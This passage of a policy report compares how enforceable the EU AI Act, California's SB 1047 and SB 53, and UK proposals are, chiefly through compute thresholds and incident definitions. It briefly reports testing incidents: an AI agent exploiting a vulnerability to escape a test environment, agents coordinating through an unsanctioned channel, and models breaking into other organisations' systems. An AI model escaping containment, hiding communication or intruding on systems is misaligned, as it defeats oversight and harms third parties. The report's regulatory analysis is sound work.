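# How ready frontier AI laws are to be implemented: the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and SB 53, and the UK proposals

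## What does a frontier AI law need before it can be enforced, and which laws are being compared?

Frontier AI laws place duties on the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. The European Union's AI Act, a broad regulation from 2024, has a chapter on these models whose duties took effect in August 2025. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but the governor vetoed it. A narrower bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. The United Kingdom has discussed a statute since 2024 but has not passed one. The two laws in force impose broadly similar duties. The largest developers must assess severe risks, take steps to limit them, and tell a public authority when something goes badly wrong. Whether the authority can enforce those duties depends on practical matters, such as whether the statute's terms are clear and whether its staff can interpret a technical test of a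 model.

### Frontier models and training compute

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, such as the large language models behind chatbots and coding agents. The same model can draft a contract, write software and answer a chemistry question. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, distinguishes frontier AI from conventional single-task tools by this breadth. The definition is hard to write into law because the frontier moves every few months, while a statute needs a threshold that stays fixed long enough for companies to comply.

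Legislators have mostly set the threshold by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. For language models, a common rule of thumb multiplies six by the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and by the number of tokens (the word fragments in the training text). A model with one billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^9 × 1.5 × 10^13, or 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The European Commission's *General FAQ* gives a similar figure, 10^23 FLOP, as typical for a model of that size trained on a large dataset. The thresholds for frontier models are much higher, at 10^25 FLOP in the AI Act and 10^26 operations in SB 53.

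Compute is a practical measure because a developer has to budget for it before training starts, whereas nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists. But it is only a rough proxy for danger. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, California's governor, Newsom (2024), objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models "could give the public a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models may prove as dangerous or more so. The legislature partly conceded the point a year later. In the findings at the head of SB 53, whose enacted text is reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), it accepted that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk (the statute's term for a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or very large damage) and that new legislation may then be necessary.

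### Why the duties fall on the developer

Most rules on AI govern its use. For example, a bank that scores borrowers with an AI system is responsible for the scores. MultiState (2025), which tracks American state legislation, described SB 53 as the first of its kind because it places duties on developers such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rather than on the "deployers" who offer AI to customers.

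Part of the reason is that one model is used in many products. The firms that build these products did not train the model and have few ways to find out how it behaves under stress. The European Commission explains that, under the AI Act, the model's provider (the Act's term for a company that develops a model and markets it under its own name) must give these firms information on the model's capabilities and limitations so that they can meet their own legal duties.

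Harm can also occur before a model has any customers. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Britain's AI minister, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in September 2026 about incidents that summer reported by OpenAI, Anthropic and the government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In one, an AI agent exploited a previously unknown vulnerability to break out of an isolated test environment. In another, hundreds of agents coordinated for several days through a channel they were not meant to have. All of the incidents arose in testing or development, so a rule for deployers would not have covered them. They only partly support imposing duties on developers, because AISI is a public testing body and a law aimed at developers would not have covered its incident. Narayan also judged that existing security practice, with comprehensive monitoring, would almost certainly have prevented every incident.

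The argument for regulating use still has support. Newsom objected that SB 1047 ignored whether a system operates in a high-risk setting and would have applied stringent standards to the most basic functions of a large system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from February 2026, Narayan (2026) set out the British government's position that, for nearly all AI systems, regulation should apply when somebody puts them to use. Neither view rules out special duties for a few companies at the frontier, and Newsom signed a law regulating developers a year after vetoing SB 1047.

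The reach of a law aimed at developers depends on where those developers are. Newsom counted 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies in California. The EU has far fewer, and it reaches foreign companies through its market. Its duties apply when a company first makes a model available in the Union, wherever the company's offices are. Most of the leading models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, which the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee describes as outside the UK's jurisdictional reach. To cover those firms, a British statute would need to apply to companies that make models available in the UK, as the EU's law does in its own market.

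### The four instruments in December 2026

| Instrument | Main dates | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026; deadline of 2 August 2027 for models on the market before August 2025 | In force, with a transition period for older models |
| California SB 1047 | Veto on 29 September 2024 | Never became law |
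| California SB 53 | Signature on 29 September 2025; in force from January 2026; first official reports due around 1 January 2027 | In force |
| United Kingdom | Government pledges in 2024; parliamentary committee reports on 14 September and 18 November 2026 | No frontier statute; several proposals |

The AI Act's model rules cover general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks. The heavier duties apply only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. For a year the duties applied while the European Commission had no power to enforce them. During that year the Commission treated companies that had signed its voluntary code, but not yet carried out every commitment, as acting in good faith. That leniency ended on 2 August 2026. The AI Omnibus, a separate amending law of July 2026, postponed the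 Act's main requirements for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027 and August 2028. The law firm Wilson Sonsini confirms that the Omnibus did not change the August 2026 start of the model enforcement powers.

The vetoed SB 1047 was the most demanding of the four texts. It would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to Brice (2024) in *California’s governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*. Developers would have needed safeguards and a full shutdown capability before training began, an independent audit every year, and a report within 72 hours of a safety incident, according to *California’s SB 53*, the Future of Privacy Forum's comparison of the two California bills. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have provided oversight.

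After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened an expert working group, and SB 53 drew on its report. SB 53 is mainly about transparency. It requires large developers to publish and follow their own safety frameworks, which describe how they assess and limit severe risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 53 does not include SB 1047's shutdown requirement, duties before training or annual audit.

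In the UK, the Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", and the government made a similar commitment in that year's King's Speech, which sets out its legislative programme. No bill has followed, according to *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs. Proposals have come from Parliament instead. *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that the Joint Committee on Human Rights called in September 2026 for a new AI law and an oversight body that would cover the entire supply chain. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework. Committees can recommend legislation, but the government decides whether to bring it forward. The government's latest statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's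 Office, 2026), called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. This is a principle for diplomacy and contains nothing that an official could enforce against a company.

### What sits below the statute

At least in Europe, much of the working detail is outside the statutes. A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and it binds everyone within its scope. An EU regulation such as the AI Act has comparable force and applies directly in every member state. Changing either normally takes a new vote, which is slow, so legislatures often let a government body set some of the detail.

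Delegated rules are the binding rules that such a body then makes. In the EU, these are either delegated acts or implementing acts. A delegated act can change parts of the law itself. The Commission must use one to adjust the compute threshold when technology advances, according to the Future of Life Institute's online edition of *Article 51*. An implementing act sets out how officials carry out the law. For example, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) specifies that access to a model for testing may include its weights, and that a provider facing a fine has at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings. The regulation entered into force on 10 August 2026, eight days after the powers it governs, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026).

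Guidelines have less force because they set out how an authority reads the law and intends to apply it, and a court may read it differently. The European Commission's guidelines add useful numbers to the Act. They give 10^23 FLOP as an indicator of a general-purpose model, which the statutory definition lacks. They also say that a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The Commission acknowledges that its guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. It is reasonable for a company to plan around the one-third rule, since the Commission also enforces the Act, but the court could still reject it.

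An EU code of practice is a voluntary document that gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply with the law. Independent experts drafted the one for general-purpose models, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to the most advanced models. The Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, while xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must persuade the Commission that their own methods are adequate.

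California's SB 53, by contrast, leaves very little to delegated rules. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that earlier drafts would have let the Attorney General rewrite those definitions by regulation, but the final version omits that power. Cal OES, the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, receives the incident reports and may make rules only to accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting standard in place of the state's own. Most of the technical detail is therefore in the safety frameworks, which the companies write themselves.

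In the UK, the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows ministers to make regulations on AI safety, chiefly against illegal AI-generated content. Rough found that they had made none by October 2026.

### Four tests and a scale

A frontier AI law needs definitions clear enough that a company's lawyers and the regulator's lawyers can agree on whether a provision applies to a particular event. Without such definitions, if an AI agent escaped from a test environment, nobody could say whether the developer had to report it.

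A frontier AI law also needs measurable thresholds, because it applies to only a few companies and must identify them. A threshold fails if the regulator cannot tell whether a company is covered, typically because the deciding number exists only in the company's own records. SB 53 states the standard well. When the Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions, it must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it.

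An enforcement body needs legal powers to act on violations and enough expert staff to read and understand safety reports. AISI has internationally recognised expertise, but it is not a regulator, and it sees new models before release only when developers choose to cooperate. The AI Office, the Commission body that supervises general-purpose models, has extensive powers, but Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate for the work ahead.

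The remaining requirement is an audit procedure, an independent way to check whether a developer did what the law or its own framework requires. Without one, a company can declare that it followed its safety framework, and no outsider has the access, method or right to check. Part of the problem is a shortage of auditors. A draft of SB 53 required annual third-party audits but delayed them until 2030. The delay was meant to give AI auditing, which the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* called a "nascent industry", time to grow. The enacted law does not require audits.

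A law can pass three of these tests and still be unenforceable because of the fourth. Each therefore needs its own answer, and a plain yes or no would hide too much, since a power that an authority has exercised differs from one that exists only on paper. Four steps capture most of the difference:

- *In force and used.* The rule binds today, and a company or authority has acted on it in a real case. The EU duties on systemic risk meet this standard, since the AI Office has received information from providers and held what the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes as technical compliance dialogues with them.
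- *In force but untested.* The rule binds, but no one has yet had to rely on it. A power to fine stays on this step until an authority opens its first case.
- *Written but missing a necessary part.* The words exist, but something they depend on does not, such as a budget, a technical standard or a set of regulations. The unused British power in the Crime and Policing Act belongs here.
- *Absent.* No binding text covers the point.

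The scale measures preparation and is a poor guide to strictness. SB 53 was easier to put into effect than SB 1047 would have been, partly because it demands less. An omitted duty therefore counts as absent, even if the legislature left it out on purpose. Voluntary practice does not raise a score either. AISI tests many frontier models, but a statutory right of access to them is absent in the UK, so a developer could stop cooperating without breaking any law. A vetoed bill or a committee's recommendation is also absent as law, however careful its wording, though the text can still show whether its drafters had worked out who would do the measuring and checking.

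## Which models and companies do the laws cover, and can the thresholds be measured?

The AI Act, SB 1047 and SB 53 all use training compute to determine which models they cover. The AI Act also lets officials add individual models to the regulated class or remove them from it. SB 1047 also used training cost, and SB 53 also uses the developer's revenue. The UK has no frontier AI statute, so it has no threshold.

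| | EU AI Act | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic line | General-purpose model: more than 10^23 FLOP, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text (an indication only) | Covered model: more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in training cost | Frontier model: more than 10^26 operations |
| Line for heavier duties | Systemic risk: presumption above 10^25 FLOP, or a Commission decision | None | Large frontier developer: group revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year |
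| Modified models | A new provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original compute (an indication only) | A new covered model if fine-tuning takes at least 3 × 10^25 operations and costs more than $10 million | Later training adds to the model's total |
| Who can change the numbers | The Commission, by delegated act | A state agency, by regulation, for the compute figures | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology |

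### The European lines

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, as text or speech, or make images or video from text. The Commission looked at eight models with between 600 million and 3.8 billion parameters, trained with between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. The criterion has exceptions. A speech-transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP is not general-purpose if it only transcribes speech, and a model below the compute threshold is general-purpose if it can do many different things well.

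The EU AI Act classes a model as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act itself presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing this threshold, or of learning that it will. Under the guidelines, providers are expected to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. The notice gives the estimate to two significant figures and explains how it was made.

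That timing seems realistic. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, an outside study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate that one to three weeks before the final pre-training begins, a developer can usually be sure its model will cross the threshold. They add that a notice at that stage gives little information about risk because there is no trained model to test yet.

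A provider can use the notice to argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider has to prove this, and the European Commission wants to see actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission doesn't accept safeguards as an argument, because it considers a risky model to be risky even with good safeguards. The duties continue to apply while the Commission considers the case. If it accepts the provider's argument, the duties end on the day the provider is told of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

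The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk when its compute is below 10^25 FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, which include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and its reach. Reach is presumed to be high once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A provider can ask for a reassessment six months after designation, but only if it has new reasons. The Commission has had the power to designate models since August 2025 and the power to fine providers since August 2026.

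Rebuttal and designation are needed because the compute threshold is fixed, while the Commission says that "high-impact" does not refer to any fixed level of capability. A model built with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have been at the frontier in 2023 and far behind it in 2026. The presumption would still apply, and the provider would have to notify the Commission and argue against it. Officials will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Each case takes staff time, and there will be more cases as the frontier moves further above the threshold.

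The Act can apply to a model that a company uses only internally, as Andrš (2026) warns in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*. The guidelines treat a model as on the EU market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a product or service it provides to others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that a laboratory uses only for its own research and not for any such process.

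### California's lines

SB 1047's final text covered a model if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The developer had to reasonably assess that cost using the average market price of cloud computing when training began. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller and more specific set of data, created a new covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Otherwise, the result was a "derivative" of the original model, and the original developer's duties extended to it.

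SB 53 keeps the 10^26 figure and drops the cost test. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. Anyone who has trained or started to train a frontier model is a frontier developer, even if the model is not released. A *large* frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must publish a safety framework, and the others have lighter duties.

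The revenue test is easy to apply, at least for listed companies with audited accounts, but it measures a company's resources rather than the danger its models pose. A start-up that raises several billion dollars and trains a leading model before it has many customers does not face the heavier duties until the year after its sales pass $500 million. A laboratory owned by a large conglomerate has those duties from the start because its parent's revenue counts.

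SB 53 has no counterpart to designation or rebuttal. It covers a model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations but not one trained with 9 × 10^25, regardless of how capable either is. This makes the law easy to administer, but it also makes coverage depend entirely on the operation count.

### Estimating a model's compute

The rule of thumb for language models, six times the parameters (N) times the training tokens (D), takes its six from the way training works. For each token, the model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to work out how each parameter should change. For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens:

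C = 6 × N × D = 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

This is 2.4 times the EU's systemic-risk threshold and about a quarter of California's threshold for frontier models. The provider would have to notify the Commission and meet the EU AI Act's systemic-risk duties, but the model would not count as a frontier model under SB 53.

Many large models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for any one token. Erben and colleagues count only these active parameters, because the rest add no computation for that token. If the model above had a trillion parameters in total, putting that figure into the formula would give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and wrongly suggest that the model had passed California's threshold as well. The formula in the Commission's guidelines uses total parameters, but the guidelines offer it only for some "dense" models, in which every parameter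 is active.

A second method multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed and their utilisation, which is the share of peak speed they achieved in practice. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 405B model on 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each of which can perform close to 10^15 operations per second. At 40 percent utilisation, a cluster of that size would need about 42 days to reach 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Utilisation normally falls between 20 and 60 percent, according to Erben and colleagues, so an outsider who knew only the number of chips and the dates could place the total no more precisely than between 1.2 and 3.6 × 10^25. That whole range is above the EU threshold of 10^25, but the range for a model trained with half the compute would fall on both sides of it.

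The hardware method also shows how SB 1047's cost test would have worked. The run above takes about 17 million chip-hours, or $33 million at an assumed price of $2 per hour. A run of 10^26 operations takes about 69 million chip-hours and costs $139 million. That exceeds the law's $100 million threshold, so at that price coverage depends only on the compute condition. If the price fell below about $1.44 per hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost less than $100 million and would not be covered. Cheaper chips would have raised the amount of compute needed for coverage without any decision by the state.

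Across 23 models, Erben and colleagues found that the two methods' estimates differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend that developers report both figures and that regulators use the geometric mean. The European Commission instead lets a provider choose its method, provided that it documents its assumptions and that the estimate is, in its best judgement, accurate to within 30 percent. A company could therefore report 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith when it had used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above the EU's 10^25 threshold. SB 53 sets no method or margin of error, and it gives no agency the power to write binding rules on either.

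### What goes into the total

A formula based on parameters and training tokens made sense when nearly all the compute went into one long run. Developers now also use compute for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from its scores, and for generating synthetic data, which is training material written by a model. The Act refers to "cumulative" compute, which under the guidelines generally includes all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. Providers may leave out testing, exploratory research, failed experiments and the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during training.

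Reinforcement learning can use far more compute to generate attempts than to learn from them. Erben and colleagues give an extreme case from 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Generating a move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and training on it took about 10^11, so counting only the training steps would have missed more than 99 percent of the compute. Erben and colleagues would count both, because the moves were made for that model and had little value for any other. The Commission's general rule also suggests counting both. SB 53 includes reinforcement learning in the total but does not specify whether to count the compute used to generate attempts or only the compute used for the updates that follow.

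The choice will not change the outcome for most models, but it can for those near a threshold. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, spent about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 reasoning model on training after the main run. With the same split, the example model would rise from 2.4 to 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP and remain between the EU and California thresholds. Its later training would have to use more than three times as much compute as the main run to pass California's threshold. But a model whose main run took 9 × 10^24 FLOP would reach 1.1 × 10^25 and enter the EU's systemic-risk class.

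The guidelines count the compute used to generate synthetic training data, including samples the developer discards, unless the data is publicly accessible. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model had generated 50 trillion tokens, of which the developer kept 5 trillion for training. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so generating all 50 trillion would add 2 × 10^25 FLOP and nearly double the total. Erben and colleagues would have excluded the compute for data that other developers could reuse, partly because it is hard to audit a dataset to find out which model generated it. They acknowledge that the Act's recitals, the explanatory text at its head, list synthetic data generation among the activities to include. SB 53 does not mention synthetic data generation.

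The largest gap concerns distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train the larger model, sensibly, because nobody knows how to divide it among all the models that learn from its outputs. But a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP on the outputs of a much larger one may acquire a good part of its abilities and still stay below both the EU's systemic-risk threshold and California's threshold. The Commission could still designate such a model as posing systemic risk, but California would need a new law to cover it.

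### Modified models

When a company changes a model it built, the European Commission treats the result as the same model, and the provider's duties continue. The one-third rule applies to changes made by somebody else. If the original model had systemic risk, a company that passes the one-third mark takes on the systemic-risk duties too, and must notify the Commission. The threshold is set as a fraction because a given change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one.

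The one-third threshold sets a very high bar for modifications of frontier models. If a model was trained with 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a third of that is 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP, which only another frontier developer could afford. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the test and calls it primarily forward-looking. Companies that do not know the original figure and cannot estimate it use a third of the statutory threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. In this example the fallback threshold is one-fortieth of the main one, and which of them applies depends on what the original developer chooses to disclose.

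The rule also assumes that significant changes take a lot of compute, and the evidence for this is mixed. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which additional training, using about 2 percent of the original compute, raised a small model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 percent. The gain was on one narrow benchmark, and small models seem to lack the flexibility of large ones. Still, a modification that uses well below a third of the original compute can evidently change a model's abilities. SB 1047's fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations had the same weakness.

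SB 53 has no separate rule for companies that modify another developer's model, and its text is ambiguous about whether they count as frontier developers. A frontier model's compute total includes the original training run and any later training that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On its own, this clause could make a small company a frontier developer for fine-tuning someone else's frontier model. However, the law defines a frontier developer by the compute that the person "has used, or intends to use", which suggests that only the company's own compute counts. This second reading is more natural, but only a court or an amendment could settle the question.

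### Who holds the numbers

The developer has the figures for parameters, tokens and chip use. If the developer rents its chips, the cloud company has some of this information too. Outsiders usually have very little. In 2025 Erben and colleagues observed that, of the companies with reasoning models, only DeepSeek had published detailed information about its training methods and compute.

Checking a training compute figure is fairly straightforward if the developer cooperates. The European Commission has been able to demand information from providers since 2 August 2026. Its staff can compare an estimate based on hardware with one based on the model's size, and a large gap is a reason to ask for the logs. The guidelines do not require providers to submit both estimates, so the AI Office may have to request the second one.

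Without that cooperation, a regulator has only indirect methods. Cloud companies could estimate the size of a training run from their records, but Erben and colleagues consider it unclear whether the AI Act gives anyone the legal authority to obtain those records. Regulators could also keep a register of large computing clusters, or require cloud companies to identify their biggest customers, as banks must. These measures would identify companies able to carry out a large run but would not show whether they had done so, and most would need cooperation between countries. Employees could report a concealed run, but SB 53's new protections for those who go to the Attorney General cover only staff responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents.

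The remaining method is to infer compute from performance. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of notable models, searched public leaderboards for models that scored at least as well as the weakest ones known to be above 10^25 FLOP. It used the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra for comparison. This is a reasonable way to list models that may be above that level, but it becomes less reliable each year because better techniques let developers reach the same score with less compute.

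Without the developer's records, a regulator can probably tell whether a model is far above or far below a threshold, but it cannot tell which side a model is on if the model is within about a factor of two of the threshold. This is a bigger problem for SB 53 than for the AI Act, because SB 53 has no other way to cover a model.

### The case against compute thresholds

In his veto message, Newsom asked whether a law should select models by the cost and number of computations needed to develop them or by a system's actual risks, whatever its size. He thought SB 1047 used the wrong test, and so warned of a "false sense of security". According to the Future of Privacy Forum, he wanted an approach "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations. Its duties are much lighter, so the two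 decisions are compatible, but his signing it makes it hard to read the veto as a rejection of all compute thresholds.

The technical objection has grown stronger since then. As training methods improve, models need less compute to reach a given level of ability. A fixed compute threshold therefore misses models more capable than those it was meant to cover, and covers a growing number that are no longer near the frontier. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) describes distillation and reinforcement learning as further pressures on the EU's threshold, and warns that the Code of Practice could matter little if models are wrongly classified. CERRE's *Technological neutrality at the heart of effective AI regulation*, a paper from a Brussels think tank, adds that rules based on training compute risk locking in particular technologies and business models.

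The hardest problem for all three texts is the compute used when a model is run. Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's early o1, work through a problem at length before answering, and do better with more time. The AI Act counts computation that enhances a model before deployment, and the two California texts count training. A developer or customer who lets a finished model work on a problem ten times longer may get a markedly more capable system without changing its legal status.

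Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these points and reply that the threshold is a first filter. A developer can work out the figure in advance at almost no cost, and universities and small firms fall below the threshold because compute is expensive. Even Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds*, a critical primer from a company that develops models, grants that compute can be verified externally and is often known early. Erben and colleagues conclude that the alternatives do worse on these criteria. They also argue that the later techniques still need extensive pre-training to work well, so a model with very little of it is unlikely to reach the frontier.

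Benchmarks are the obvious alternative, since they measure ability directly. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* includes a proposal to combine scores from several general tests and compare the result with a reference model chosen by the regulator. Experts would oversee the choice of tests, and the method would need updating every six months. This would keep up with frontier models much better than a number in a statute, but it would give officials a good deal more work and would produce no result until the model had been trained.

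The argument that the compute test is a first filter is convincing only if another step follows it. Under the AI Act, the Commission can designate models that the test missed, and providers can rebut the classification of models that it wrongly included, provided that the Commission has enough staff to handle both. SB 53 follows its compute test with a revenue test, which narrows the group further and cannot bring in a dangerous model that the compute test missed. The legislature knew this and promised to revisit the issue.

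### How many models and companies are covered

The available figures are estimates by outside researchers, and most are projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* projected 10 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. The wide range reflects how uncertain these projections are. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to cross the EU's threshold within months.

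The laws cover far fewer companies than models, because each leading developer has several models. Epoch AI's search for models above 10^25 FLOP focused on a short list that included Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia and ByteDance. California should cover even fewer companies, because its compute threshold is higher and its main duties also depend on a revenue test. The EU treats a provider's later versions of a model as the same model, so it has fewer models to oversee than a count of releases would suggest.

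The number of models above the thresholds is rising quickly because training compute is growing. For notable models, it grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, according to Erben and colleagues. At that rate, the tenfold gap between the EU and Californian thresholds represents about a year and a half of growth, so raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 FLOP would help only temporarily. Epoch AI concludes that a regulator must either cope with a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

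### How the numbers can change

The Commission's power to adjust the AI Act's threshold by delegated act also covers the benchmarks and indicators for judging high-impact capabilities. The European Parliament and the member states have three months to object to each delegated act, and can extend that period by another three.

So far this power has led to discussion but no change in the threshold. In July 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues recommended 10^26 FLOP that year, arguing that the existing threshold would cover too many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act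 secondary legislation* (2026), relying on a report of an internal note, said in February 2026 that a review of the threshold was among the Commission's priorities for the year, but that the Commission had moved the criteria for systemic risk down the list. By April the Commission had not committed to an update, and the official text of Article 51, consolidated as of 27 July 2026, still sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP.

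There are reasons both to lower the compute threshold and to raise it. Developers can now reach the same ability with less compute, so a lower threshold would be needed to keep catching equally capable models, but limited staff is a reason to cover fewer of them. The choice depends on whether the law is meant to catch every model above a certain level of danger or only the few most advanced. Erben and colleagues prefer the second aim and suggest a class of the 10 to 20 most advanced models, with a review twice a year. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits that aim better, since it refers to the most advanced models. But a higher threshold would release models that are now as capable as those that worried legislators in 2023, and the Commission would have to designate any it wanted to cover again.

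Under SB 1047, California's Government Operations Agency would have reset the compute thresholds by regulation every year from 2027, with the approval of the Board of Frontier Models. The $100 million cost condition would have stayed in the statute, so the agency could not have extended the law to models that cost less to train, which Newsom said the bill overlooked.

SB 53 returns control of the thresholds to the legislature, and the Department of Technology's first yearly recommendations are due by 1 January 2027. The department must consult academics, companies and the open-source community, and follow any federal definition consistent with the law's purposes. Any change would need both houses' approval and the governor's signature, so the 2025 figures will probably apply for most or all of 2027.

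## Which harms and incidents do the laws define, and did the definitions hold in 2026?

SB 1047, SB 53 and the EU AI Act all define, in very different words, the harm that developers must guard against and the events they must report. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. A California official told legislators that OpenAI's case fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. OpenAI reported the case to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act required the company to do so.

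### The harms the laws aim to prevent

The California Legislature built SB 1047 around "critical harm". The final text listed four forms of it, and a covered model had to cause or "materially enable" the harm:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
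- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity.

The bill gave no number for "mass casualties", and its last item left the list open.

SB 53 sets a higher damage threshold. It defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft. An earlier draft set the casualty threshold at more than 100 deaths, according to a California Assembly analysis. The enacted law excludes risks from information that is already public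 in a similar form.

The AI Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and has a significant impact on the EU market. That impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through the products built on the model. The definition contains no figures, but the Code of Practice makes it more concrete by naming four risks that its signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

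California's figures are most useful after a disaster, when officials can count the deaths and losses. Before one, a regulator has to argue about deaths that might happen. Even after a disaster, the meaning of "single incident" could be disputed. If an AI system defrauded a million people of $2,000 each, the loss would be $2 billion, but the developer could argue that these were a million separate incidents.

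### The events developers must report

SB 1047 would have required a report of any event that "demonstrably" increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The event had to involve a model acting on its own without a user's request, the escape or theft of its weights, a critical failure of its technical or administrative controls, or its unauthorised use to cause critical harm.

SB 53 has four categories of critical safety incident:

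- *Weights:* unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their modification or removal, that results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophe:* harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
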